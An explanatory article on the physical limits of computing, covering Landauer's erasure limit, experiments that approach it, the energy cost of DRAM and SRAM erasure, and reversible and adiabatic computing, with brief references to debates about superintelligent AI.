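# Physical limits on what machines can compute and do

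## What counts as a limit on a machine

Chips, abacuses and brains all compute by physical means, so physics can restrict how much energy a computation takes, how long it lasts and how small the device can be. The study of such limits is older than the electronic computer. In the nineteenth century physicists worked out how efficient a steam engine could be, and their work led to thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. In the 1940s Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories found the maximum amount of information that a noisy channel can carry, whatever the code. Around 1960 Rolf Landauer and John Swanson, at IBM, began to look for similar limits on computing. Bennett and Landauer (1985), in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*, describe the aim as finding laws that hold for all information processing, however a machine carries it out. They also admit that the limits found so far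 were "terribly far away" from the practical concerns of engineers at the time.

A non-biological agent is a manufactured system that takes in information and acts on it, such as a computer, a robot, or a hypothetical machine a few nanometres across. Writers on advanced AI often claim that only the laws of physics limit what such an agent could do. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible*, an explanatory text about AI far more capable than any human, refers to "the only hard limit being the laws of physics".

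Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "could" means. There are at least three readings, and an argument for one of them is not yet an argument for the others:

1. Physical possibility: no law of nature rules out that some machine does the task.
2. Buildability: engineers, or machines, could in time get from today's tools and materials to a machine that does it.
3. Present ability: a particular machine could do it soon, with the knowledge, power and equipment it has.

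As far as anyone knows, no physical law rules out a computer that does the work of a present-day chip with a thousandth of the energy. Physics alone does not settle whether engineers, starting from today's factories, could build one after years of work. No existing data centre can reach that efficiency next month, because it has to run on the chips it has.

In *Constructor Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch (2012) defines a task as possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a machine could perform it or on how well the machine could keep its ability to perform it again. He calls a lack of knowledge or wealth a "parochial" obstacle, which does not make a task impossible. (By wealth he means the set of transformations that someone or something could bring about without new knowledge, which is close to present ability.) The definition partly covers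 whether the machine can be built. If the laws let a machine go on existing once it exists, but allow no route to it from naturally occurring materials, Deutsch counts its task as impossible. He also argues that knowledge is all that ever separates a possible task from an achieved one, which is a much stronger claim than the definition.

The description of a task must also include its time limit and the resources available. Deutsch applies the division between forbidden and achievable to a transformation "in a given time with given resources", in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* reproduced in the newsletter post *Travelling at the speed of light*. Sending a probe to another star is a different task from sending one there within a year, and the speed of light rules out only the second.

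People arguing about AI often switch between these readings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to match one firing, the machine would be 10,000 times faster. They say this is a point about what is physically possible, not an estimate of what a full simulation of a neuron would take.

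Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is mostly concerned with present ability. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, then lists what would still slow them down: the pace at which cells grow, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and, only at the end, physical law. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra raises the example of self-driving cars. The cars have to meet failures on real roads before their makers can learn from them, and that takes time however clever the software is.

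Amodei expects most of these obstacles to loosen over the years, so his disagreement with people who expect faster change is largely about pace. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader asks how anybody could be confident that there is no way at all to speed up or get round most of the bottlenecks. That is a fair question about what can be built, but it does not show that a given system could get round them next year.

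### Five kinds of limit

Some limits come from physical law. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so a message between two computers 3,000 kilometres apart takes at least a hundredth of a second, however much money is spent on the connection. Such a limit could fail if the physics behind it turns out to be wrong. Newton's theory of gravity had extensive support until observations turned up that did not fit it. Michael Frank, a specialist in the physics of computing, thinks similar surprises are unlikely to matter much here. In *Physical Limits of Computing*, he points out that the remaining puzzles of particle physics concern energies and distances so extreme that the answers will probably have no use in ordinary machines.

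Other limits come from mathematics. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. Neither more energy nor a quantum computer would change this. The proof does not rule out answering the question for particular programs. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, remarks that software developers do this whenever they review each other's code.

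A limit can also be specific to one technology. An ordinary chip represents a bit by the voltage on a wire, and it changes the bit by charging or discharging the wire. A full cycle of charging and discharging turns CV² of energy into heat, where C is the capacitance (how much charge the wire takes per volt) and V is the supply voltage. With a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) and a supply of 0.7 volts, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a design study for robot hardware, uses this kind of switching energy as its realistic floor, because the more basic thermodynamic limit doesn't account for how transistors switch. Engineers can change this floor by lowering the voltage (Markov puts the lowest workable value near 0.2 volts), recovering some of the charge, or representing the bit by something other than charge, such as the spin of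 an electron.

Resources set limits too, and available power is the plainest case. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) has a formula for it. Suppose a building draws P watts, a fraction η of any power meant for the chips survives conversion and distribution, and the cooling plant removes COP joules of heat for every joule it consumes. The power left for computing is then at most

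η × P × COP / (1 + COP).

With η at 0.9 and COP at 4, a supply of 100 megawatts leaves 72 megawatts for the chips. The owner can raise this cap by buying more electricity, whereas the speed of light is fixed.

The last kind of limit is a lack of information. Nobody can calculate a quantity that no one has measured and that does not follow from anything already known. Amodei's example is particle physics, where theorists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. A much more intelligent theorist might do little better, except by speeding up construction of the next accelerator. New measurements can close some of these gaps, but others never close completely because, as AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* notes, perfectly precise measurement does not seem possible in our universe.

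Engineers classify limits differently. Markov's table has rows for fundamental, material, device, circuit and system limits, and it puts Turing's theorem in the same row as the speed of light. It seems better to separate those two when asking what machines could ever do, because a discovery in physics could revise the limit set by the speed of light but would not change Turing's proof.

### Bounds, assumptions and headroom

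A bound is a value that no system of a stated kind can pass under stated assumptions, though people tend to forget the assumptions when they remember the value.

The Abbe diffraction limit, for example, is the width of the smallest spot to which a lens can focus light. It equals the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a number that describes how wide a cone of light the lens handles. Chip makers print circuits using lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and apertures up to about 1.4. By the usual reasoning, the smallest printable feature is half a spot wide, or 69 nanometres. Yet manufacturers used the same lasers for the chip generations named 45 and 22 nanometres, and later 14. They lit the mask (the stencil for the circuit) from chosen angles and used computers to distort its pattern so that the blurred image came out right. The diffraction limit still held, but the size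 of the smallest spot did not determine the size of the smallest transistor. Markov advises examining a limit's assumptions as soon as it gets in the way.

A bound can also be true but have no practical effect. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. According to Markov, two calculations from basic physics allowed this trend another 150 and 600 years, while the semiconductor industry's forecasters expected 10 to 20. The physics was sound, but costs and materials would stop the trend long before it approached those bounds. A bound can also be too far above human performance to show that machines cannot outdo people. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that prediction has real limits, but finds that they put hardly any meaningful ceiling on AI, which could still improve a good deal on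 human performance.

Headroom is the factor between what a system does now and a given bound. Large headroom does not mean that systems will improve by that factor. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd cautions that designers may never reach the limits he derives, however ingenious they become, although small quantum computers have already reached some of them in a narrow setting.

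### Bits, entropy and units of energy

Headroom is often so large that it is easiest to count in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a million is six orders of magnitude above one.

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Three switches, each on or off, have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible settings, and specifying one of them takes three bits. In general, specifying one of N equally likely states takes log₂ N bits. Entropy is the information an observer lacks about the actual state, also measured in bits. For someone who knows nothing about the three switches, the entropy is three bits. If they learn the position of the middle switch, four settings remain and the entropy drops to two bits. When some states are more likely than others, Shannon's formula gives the entropy as the sum of −p log₂ p over all states, where p is the probability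 of each state.

Frank uses this count to connect information with heat. The atoms of a warm object can be in an enormous number of states, and adding energy makes more states available. Temperature measures how much energy it takes to multiply the number of states by a fixed factor. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature to energy and equals 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Multiplying the number of states by e, about 2.72, takes an energy of kT, where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero, so a warm room at 27 °C is at 300 kelvin). Doubling the number of states, which adds one bit of entropy, takes kT times the natural logarithm of 2, or kT ln 2.

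The thermal energy, kT, is roughly the energy of the random jostling of any small part at temperature T. At 300 kelvin, it is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A joule is about the work needed to lift an apple one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) compares with the megawatt-hours used to train a large AI model.

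The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. The numbers can be 64, 16 or fewer bits long, and shorter ones cost less energy, so a figure in FLOP per joule means little without the format. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.)

### What 100 watts can erase

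Erasing a bit means resetting it to a fixed value whatever it held before. By Landauer's principle, erasing a random bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat on average. This Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. A machine that gives off 100 watts of heat in a room at that temperature can therefore erase at most

100 / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²² bits per second.

The figure holds for any design and any material. A 100-watt chip that erased more random bits than this at 300 kelvin would break the second law of thermodynamics. At 30 kelvin, the same 100 watts could erase ten times as many, but a refrigerator would need additional power to pump the heat back up to room temperature.

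Real chips are far below this rate. Markov reported in 2014 that chips had fewer than a billion logic gates (the small circuits that combine bits) and clock speeds of 3 to 4 gigahertz. If a billion gates each erased one bit at every tick of a 3-gigahertz clock, the chip would erase 3 × 10¹⁸ bits a second, about a ten-thousandth of the bound. The true rate was lower still, because such chips could not run all their circuits at once. Future chips should not be expected to close the gap completely. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a machine reaches the Landauer limit only if it stays in equilibrium throughout, which would take forever, so any computation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy than the limit.

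The figure of 3.5 × 10²² limits how many bits a machine can erase per second on 100 watts, not how many calculations it can do. Bennett and Landauer found no minimum energy for computing, only for discarding information, so a machine that discarded less could in principle calculate more on the same power. An ordinary chip would reach the limit at fewer calculations, because a single FLOP involves many erasures, and any comparison has to assume how many. A reader in the LessWrong discussion assumed 16 bit flips per operation for an Nvidia graphics chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This put the chip about seven orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit, which the reader said was probably a little high because multiplying two numbers involves more than flipping 16 bits. With a thousand flips per operation, the same chip would be some sixty times closer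 to the limit.

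## The energy cost of erasing information

The figure of 3.5 × 10²² erasures per second on 100 watts follows from the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 per random bit. Two puzzles led physicists to that limit. In 1948 John von Neumann asked whether a computer at temperature T has to give off heat, and in 1961 Landauer answered that it does when it erases information. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) traces the other puzzle to James Clerk Maxwell, who in 1867 imagined a demon guarding a door between two halves of a box of gas. The demon would let fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, making one half hot and the other cold without doing any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that the demon could in principle observe the molecules and record what it saw without dissipating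 energy, but that clearing its memory to start again would take at least as much energy as it had gained.

### From two possible states to one

Take a box that contains a single gas molecule and stands in air at temperature T. A removable wall divides the box in half. If the molecule is on the left the box stores a 0, and if it is on the right the box stores a 1. An operator who does not know which side the molecule is on can reset the box to 0 as follows:

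1. Pull out the wall. The molecule now wanders through the whole box, and the old value is gone. This step takes no work.
2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until it reaches the middle, which leaves the molecule in the left half.
3. Put the wall back and withdraw the piston. This takes no work either, because the right half is empty.

Only the second step requires work. A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, and adding up pressure times change in volume, from the full box down to half of it, gives kT ln 2. The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, so it is the same at the end as at the start, and all the work goes into the air as heat.

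The piston is one method among many. To show that no other method can do better, it is enough to count entropy. Before the reset the memory has two equally likely states, so its entropy is k ln 2 (one bit, in physical units). Afterwards it has one possible state and no entropy. By the second law, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain Q/T of entropy when they absorb heat Q. It follows that Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

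Q ≥ kT ln 2.

*Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2024) gives the modern form of the rule, which covers any starting and finishing probabilities. The entropy that flows out as heat must at least match the drop in the system's entropy. A bit that is 1 nine times out of ten has an entropy of only 0.33k, so erasing it can release as little as 0.33 kT of heat. Erasing bits one at a time can also waste energy. Suppose a machine holds two copies of the same random bit. The pair has only two possible states, so clearing both must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, but a circuit that clears each copy without reference to the other must release at least twice as much.

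### Logical and thermodynamic irreversibility

Erasure is logically irreversible, because nobody can work out from the final 0 what the bit was before. It need not be thermodynamically irreversible, which would mean increasing the total entropy of the system and its surroundings. With the slow piston, the memory loses k ln 2 of entropy and the air gains exactly k ln 2, so the total does not change. This is a counterexample to what Chattopadhyay and colleagues write in the abstract of their review, that "any logically irreversible process accompanies entropy production". An operator could run the process backwards, letting the molecule push the piston out while the box draws kT ln 2 of heat from the air. The box would then hold a random bit, though not the original one.

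The limit applies to the average over many erasures. In any one run, the molecule may hit the piston less often than usual, and the heat released may be less than kT ln 2. Experimenters therefore repeat an erasure hundreds or thousands of times and compare the average heat with the limit.

### Does the derivation assume what it proves?

According to *Information Is Not Physical* (2026), theorists disputed Landauer's principle for decades. One objection is that its derivation assumes the second law, so using the principle to defend that law against Maxwell's demon is circular. The objection seems right about the demon, but it weakens the case for a limit on machines much less, because a device that beat the limit would have to break the second law, and no known device does.

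The kT ln 2 limit on erasure can also be derived without assuming the second law. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, treat the memory and its surroundings as one quantum system, which starts in thermal equilibrium and then follows the ordinary laws of quantum motion. The work done on it equals the change in its free energy (the energy available for work at a fixed temperature) plus kT times a relative entropy, which measures how far the final state is from equilibrium. Relative entropy is mathematically never negative, so the work is at least the change in free energy. If a memory has two states of equal energy, raising the energy of one until the memory is never in it increases the free energy by kT ln 2, and therefore takes at least that much work. Because the proof assumes a thermal starting state, it does not cover surroundings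 that begin out of equilibrium.

### Tests on beads, cantilevers and vortices

Antoine Bérut and colleagues made the first experimental test in 2012, half a century after Landauer's paper. They held a microscopic bead in liquid with optical tweezers, which trap small objects in focused laser light. The light created a double well, an energy landscape with two dips separated by a barrier. The bead represented 0 in one dip and 1 in the other. When the researchers erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released fell towards kT ln 2. Other groups have since approached the limit with nanomagnets, electrical circuits and single trapped ions.

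Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, use a cantilever, a tiny springy beam whose tip trembles by about a nanometre in air at room temperature. A fast feedback circuit adjusts the voltage on a nearby electrode so that the tip moves as if it were in a double well with a barrier of 12.5 kT. In the first half of an erasure, the wells merge and the tip starts to jump between them, so the bit is lost. In the second half, the wells move apart again while a high barrier keeps the tip on the chosen side. When each erasure took roughly a fifth of a second, about a hundred times as long as the cantilever needs to settle, the team came within 1% of the Landauer limit.

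A cold memory can use much less energy in absolute terms. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) used an alternating current to drive a vortex, a small whirl of current around a thread of magnetic field, back and forth between two resting places in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. Each cycle used as little as four times the Landauer limit, or about 1.6 × 10⁻²² joules. This moved the bit but did not erase it, because a steady alternating drive never resets the bit to a fixed value. In the team's simulations, a true erasure used energy within a factor of ten of the limit.

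### A memory cell that stays above the limit

None of these devices resembles the memory in an ordinary computer. No redesign can beat the limit, but real machines can use only a few of the processes that physics allows, which is a good reason to measure real circuits. Wolpert and colleagues cite this restriction when they call the limit "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers", but that judgment is too harsh.

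*Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (Shimizu, Chida and colleagues, 2025), published in *Physical Review Letters* in March 2026, reports an experiment at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the main working memory of most computers. Each cell stores charge on a capacitor, which a transistor connects to a wire called the bitline. In the NTT cell, one or more surplus electrons on the capacitor meant 1, and zero or fewer meant 0. A second transistor beside the capacitor acted as a sensor, because the current through it jumped whenever a single electron arrived or left. Since the team knew the bitline voltage and the number of electrons at every moment, they could calculate the heat released or absorbed each time an electron moved on or off the capacitor. The cell was on a stage at 300 kelvin, and the fluctuations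 in the electron count implied a temperature of 305 kelvin, give or take 5, so the sensor had hardly warmed the cell.

The team ran 1,998 cycles at a time, half starting with a cell set to 0 and half with a cell set to 1. To erase the cell to 1, they held the bitline at the voltage midway between the two values until the charge settled, then slowly swept the voltage towards the 1 side. Longer sweeps left fewer cells with the wrong value.

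The average heat was above the Landauer limit at every setting, and it rose as the error rate fell. Nearly all the heat came from the settling at the start and almost none from the slow sweep, and the total did not depend on how quickly the electrons moved. This result therefore cannot be explained by high speed or by the circuits around each cell, which NTT (2026) notes engineers had usually blamed for the gap between real memories and the limit.

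Erasing a random bit in a DRAM cell wastes energy even when done slowly, because the cell's energy landscape has only one well. A bead in a double well can rest at the bottom of either well, so a random bit is already in equilibrium and a slow erasure can start from there without loss. A capacitor's energy instead rises with the square of the charge's distance from a single lowest point. The bitline voltage moves this well sideways and the transistor changes how often electrons hop, but neither can create a second well. A DRAM cell that may hold either value is therefore out of equilibrium, partway up one side of the well or the other, and the charge stays there only because the transistor blocks it. When the transistor lets electrons through, the charge moves to the bottom of the well and the energy turns into heat.

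Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure*, a theoretical analysis from July, calculate this loss. Thermal motion spreads the charge for each stored value into a bell curve. Let z be the number of standard deviations from the centre of that curve to the dividing line between 0 and 1. One standard deviation up the side of the well corresponds to an energy of ½kT, and energy grows with the square of distance, so settling releases ½z²kT. The tail of the curve beyond the dividing line gives the chance of an error. For a capacitor that holds many electrons, the formula gives these values:

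| Chance of error | z | Heat from settling | Multiple of the Landauer limit for that error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 2.7 kT | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.8 kT | 7 |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 | 11 kT | 16 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0 | 18 kT | 26 |

Ordinary circuits operate at a much larger z. For a capacitance of one femtofarad and a swing of 0.7 volts, z is about 170 and settling releases roughly 15,000 kT. Guarding against thermal errors alone would require a far smaller z.

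This loss is specific to one kind of circuit, and the July analysis describes a way to avoid it. The loss depends on the ratio of the energy needed to put a single electron on the capacitor to the thermal energy kT. In the NTT cell this ratio was about 0.3, so thermal motion spread the charge over several electron numbers. If the ratio is large, only two states are thermally accessible, zero electrons and one. At the midway voltage these have equal energy, so a random bit is already in equilibrium, as it is in a double well. The cell then releases no settling heat and can reach the Landauer limit.

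A ratio of about 4 would bring the cell close to the limit at an error rate of 2.6%. To reach this ratio, the NTT device would have to run below about 25 kelvin. A room-temperature cell would need a capacitance below one attofarad (10⁻¹⁸ farads), which the team considers within reach of present single-electron technology. Nobody has yet measured a cell near this ratio. Such a cell would also be harder to read, because its two values would differ by about one electron, and the calculation leaves out the energy needed to amplify such a small signal.

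### The price of speed

The piston has to move slowly, and a computer cannot wait. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least work W that erases a bit in a time τ when the operator can shape the energy landscape at will. Their bit is a particle in a double well, in surroundings with enough friction that it never coasts. They found that

ln 2 + Var/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var/(Dτ).

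Here Var is the variance of the particle's starting position, and D is its diffusion coefficient, which measures how fast it spreads out by random motion. The extra work is inversely proportional to the time allowed because of friction. Dragging a particle a distance d in a time τ takes a force proportional to the speed, d/τ, and the work is that force times d, so it is proportional to d²/τ. The two bounds differ by a factor of four because a slow erasure carries the particle to the other well, whereas a very fast one only needs to push it over the dividing line, which is half as far.

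Suppose the wells are half a micrometre apart and D is one square micrometre per second, which is about right for a half-micrometre bead in water. The variance is then about 0.06 square micrometres. The minimum work to erase the bit in one second is at most 0.82 kT, close to the limit of 0.69 kT. For an erasure in a tenth of a second, the minimum is at most 1.9 kT, and for a hundredth of a second it is between 3.8 and 13 kT. If the wells were ten times closer together and D were the same, each of these erasures could run a hundred times faster for the same work.

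The early experiments used more work than necessary. Proesmans and colleagues put the extra work in the 2012 bead experiment at 5.7 times the least possible for its speed, and in two later tests at three to four times. In *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport* (2025), Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues rapidly scanned a laser to create almost any energy landscape they wanted around a half-micrometre bead. They then changed the landscape from two wells to one along the path that, in theory, requires the least work. Over more than 5,000 repetitions with each of three beads, the average work matched the minimum for the erasure's speed within experimental error. They repeated this for several levels of accuracy and found that more accurate erasures took more work at the same speed.

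The simple rule does not cover every device. The cantilever used by Barros and colleagues has little friction, and when they erased it faster than it could exchange heat with the air, the work grew more slowly than the rule for long erasures predicts. Erasing this fast resembles compressing a gas in an insulated cylinder. It doubles the temperature of the memory, and the compression itself takes an average of kT of work instead of kT ln 2. The team used machine learning to find good ways of driving the cantilever at these speeds, and the best needed a quarter of the work that the standard method did.

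Quantum mechanics appears to set its own time scale for erasure. For a bit stored as the presence or absence of one electron, Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet found that erasure requires some energy beyond the Landauer limit, however strongly the bit interacts with its surroundings. This extra energy is about 2.6 kT multiplied by ħ/(kTτ), where τ is the duration of the erasure and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At 300 kelvin, ħ/kT is about 25 femtoseconds (25 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). By this formula, an erasure in one picosecond, a few hundred times shorter than a clock tick in a present-day processor, would require only about a tenth more energy than the Landauer limit. The formula assumes very precise control over both the electron's energy and its coupling to the surroundings, so it describes what physics permits and does not provide a design for a device.

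### The price of reliability

A memory must also keep its bit after writing it. Thermal motion sometimes carries a particle over the barrier between the wells, at a rate of about r₀e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier and r₀ is the number of attempts per second. Each extra 2.3 kT of height makes these accidental flips ten times rarer. With a billion attempts per second, a barrier of about 40 kT gives one flip every ten years on average. Limiting a memory of a billion bits to one flip in total over the same period takes a barrier of about 61 kT. For the vortex experiment, Fridman and colleagues calculated that an undriven vortex would hop about once in twelve days between one pair of resting places, and about once in 10⁴⁵ seconds between another pair. If the attempt rates were equal, a difference of about 90 kT in barrier height would account for this.

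A higher barrier need not produce more heat. The cantilever had a barrier of 12.5 kT and still reached kT ln 2, because the feedback circuit lowered the barrier gently and recovered the energy when raising it again. The Landauer limit hardly depends on accuracy. It is 0.64 kT for an erasure that fails once in a hundred times and 0.69 kT for a perfect one. Reliability takes a lot of energy when a circuit dissipates the energy that separates its two states, as DRAM does.

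Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, simulated both main kinds of working memory with a circuit model in which single electrons hop at random. Higher voltages gave fewer errors but more heat. Their DRAM cell did best when erased very slowly, but at the higher of the two voltages they tried (about 0.16 volts), the average heat still levelled off near 90 kT. This heat remains because the operator has to use the same voltage sweep whether the cell holds a 1 or a 0. A slow sweep that starts from a high voltage drains a stored 1 with almost no loss, but a stored 0 must first charge up abruptly.

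DRAM must be rewritten regularly because its charge leaks away, but static random-access memory (SRAM) does not need regular rewriting. An SRAM cell contains two small circuits connected so that each one's output sets the other's input, which gives the pair two stable states. The circuits need a constant voltage to hold a state, and that voltage drives a small leakage current for as long as the cell is on. Erasing the cell quickly wastes energy through abrupt changes, but taking longer increases the loss from leakage, so an intermediate time wastes the least energy. At the same voltage as before, the heat at this best time was about 360 kT. At half that voltage, leakage mattered more and the range of good erasure times was much narrower.

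## Computing without erasing information

The Landauer limit applies only to erased bits, so it sets no minimum heat for a machine that erases nothing. Ordinary logic erases information constantly. For example, an AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Random inputs hold two bits of entropy, but the output holds only 0.81. A gate that keeps only its output therefore loses 1.19 bits per operation and must release at least 0.82 kT of heat on average.

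Landauer wondered whether a machine could keep a record of every step instead of erasing information. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, he decided the records would soon fill the memory and dropped the idea. His colleague Charles Bennett found a way round the problem in 1973.

### Gates that keep their inputs

A gate is reversible if each output could have come from only one input. The standard example is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1:

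| Input (a, b, c) | Output (a, b, c) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

All eight outputs are different, and applying the gate a second time restores the input. With c set to 0, the gate computes AND, since the third output is 1 only if a and b are both 1. With c set to 1, the third output is the opposite (NAND), and NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit. With b set to 1 and c to 0, the gate copies a. DeBenedictis (2026) notes in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* that physics sets no minimum on the heat from gates of this kind.

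The drawback is that the gate also outputs a and b, even when they are not needed, so a long calculation leaves many intermediate results behind. Wiping them at the end only postpones the erasures.

### Compute, copy, run backwards

Bennett's method clears the intermediate results without erasing them:

1. Run the calculation forwards in reversible steps, keeping the intermediate results in a scratch memory that starts as all zeros.
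2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Undo the steps of the calculation in reverse order. The scratch memory returns to zeros, and the machine is left with the input and the answer.

To compute a AND b AND c, for example, one Toffoli gate puts a AND b into a scratch bit. A second gate combines the scratch bit with c and puts the answer into a blank bit. Applying the first gate again returns the scratch bit to 0, because a and b have not changed. Clearing the scratch bit this way brings the total from two gates to three.

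Reusing the memory that holds the answer requires erasing the answer. Erasing a random 64-bit answer releases at least 44 kT of heat, however many steps the calculation took.

The price is time and memory. Running everything forwards and then backwards takes about twice as long as an ordinary calculation, and the scratch memory needs room for a record of every step. In 1989 Bennett showed how to trade one against the other. The machine divides the run into segments, keeps step records for only one segment at a time, and saves its complete state at some of the boundaries. It clears a saved state by recomputing it from an earlier one. To cross two segments, it saves the state in the middle, saves the state at the end, and then clears the middle one, which makes three operations for two segments. Applying the same trick to halves of halves takes 3¹⁰ operations for 2¹⁰ segments. For a calculation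 of 1,048,576 steps, the options include:

| Method | Time, compared with an ordinary run | Step records held at once | Most saved states held at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run forwards and back | 2 times | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| 32 groups of 32 segments | 8 times | 1,024 | 63 |
| 1,024 segments, halved repeatedly | 115 times | 1,024 | 11 |

In a real circuit, every extra step also loses some energy. A machine that takes 115 times as many steps saves energy only if each step wastes less than a hundredth as much as a step in an ordinary machine.

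### Charging slowly

A chip made of reversible gates would still run hot if it switched its wires abruptly, as ordinary chips do. Abrupt switching dissipates CV² per cycle, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage, half when the wire charges and half when it discharges. Thornton (2026) explains in *RENESIS* that, at a given voltage, neither a slower clock nor a less resistive transistor changes the loss per cycle.

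Adiabatic charging avoids the sudden jump. The supply voltage rises steadily from 0 to V over a time t, and the wire's voltage follows close behind. A charge of CV flows in time t, so the current is CV/t. A current I through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, which over the whole ramp comes to

(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × (RC/t).

The formula holds when t is much longer than RC. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply and can be reused in the next cycle.

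A capacitance of one femtofarad charged through a resistance of 10,000 ohms has a time constant, RC, of ten picoseconds. Raising the voltage steadily to 0.7 volts over one nanosecond wastes 1% of CV², or 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which is a fiftieth of what abrupt charging wastes. If nothing else lost energy, a ramp of 1.7 microseconds would reduce the waste to the Landauer limit, and a slower one would reduce it below the limit.

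Slow charging only works if the supply and the wire are at the same voltage when they connect. If a wire at 0.7 volts is connected to a supply at 0, its energy turns into heat. To discharge the wire slowly, the circuit needs other bits that determine whether the wire holds a 1 or a 0, so that the charge takes the right path. Thornton points out that erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit, when those other bits are gone, therefore dissipates the full CV² rather than kT ln 2. The DRAM cell that Chen and Limmer simulated wasted energy for a similar reason, because it got the same voltage sweep whichever bit it held. In the example above, CV² is about 170,000 times the Landauer limit, so avoiding erasure can save a lot of energy even in chips that operate far above the limit.

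*Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier* (Hänninen, Lu and colleagues, 2013) reports a simulation of a circuit that applies Bennett's idea directly. The circuit is clocked so that its stages charge one after another and discharge in reverse order, so each stage still has its inputs when its charge flows back.

Halving the speed of an adiabatic chip halves the energy it loses per operation. The chip does half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, says in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025) that running the clock at half speed cuts "your energy by a factor of four", which is true of energy per second but not per operation. If 100 adiabatic chips draw 100 watts each, they use 10 kilowatts. At half speed each draws 25 watts, so 200 chips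 can do the same work for 5 kilowatts. At a quarter of the speed, 400 chips can do it for 2.5 kilowatts. This suits AI, where many similar calculations can run side by side, much better than a job whose steps have to follow one another.

Whether running chips more slowly is worthwhile depends on their price. A chip that costs $30,000 and draws one kilowatt for five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour uses about $3,500 of electricity. Running at half speed would save $1,750 but require a second $30,000 chip to do the same work. Slowing down makes more sense where chips are cheap, or where the owner cannot get more power or remove more heat at a reasonable price.

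### Ice River

Vaire built its first test chip, Ice River, on a 22-nanometre process. The chip's resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum, powers the logic and recovers its charge. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, said in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that no earlier chip had combined reversible logic with such a power supply on the chip itself. Earley said in Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the team put most of its effort into the resonator and deliberately kept the logic simple.

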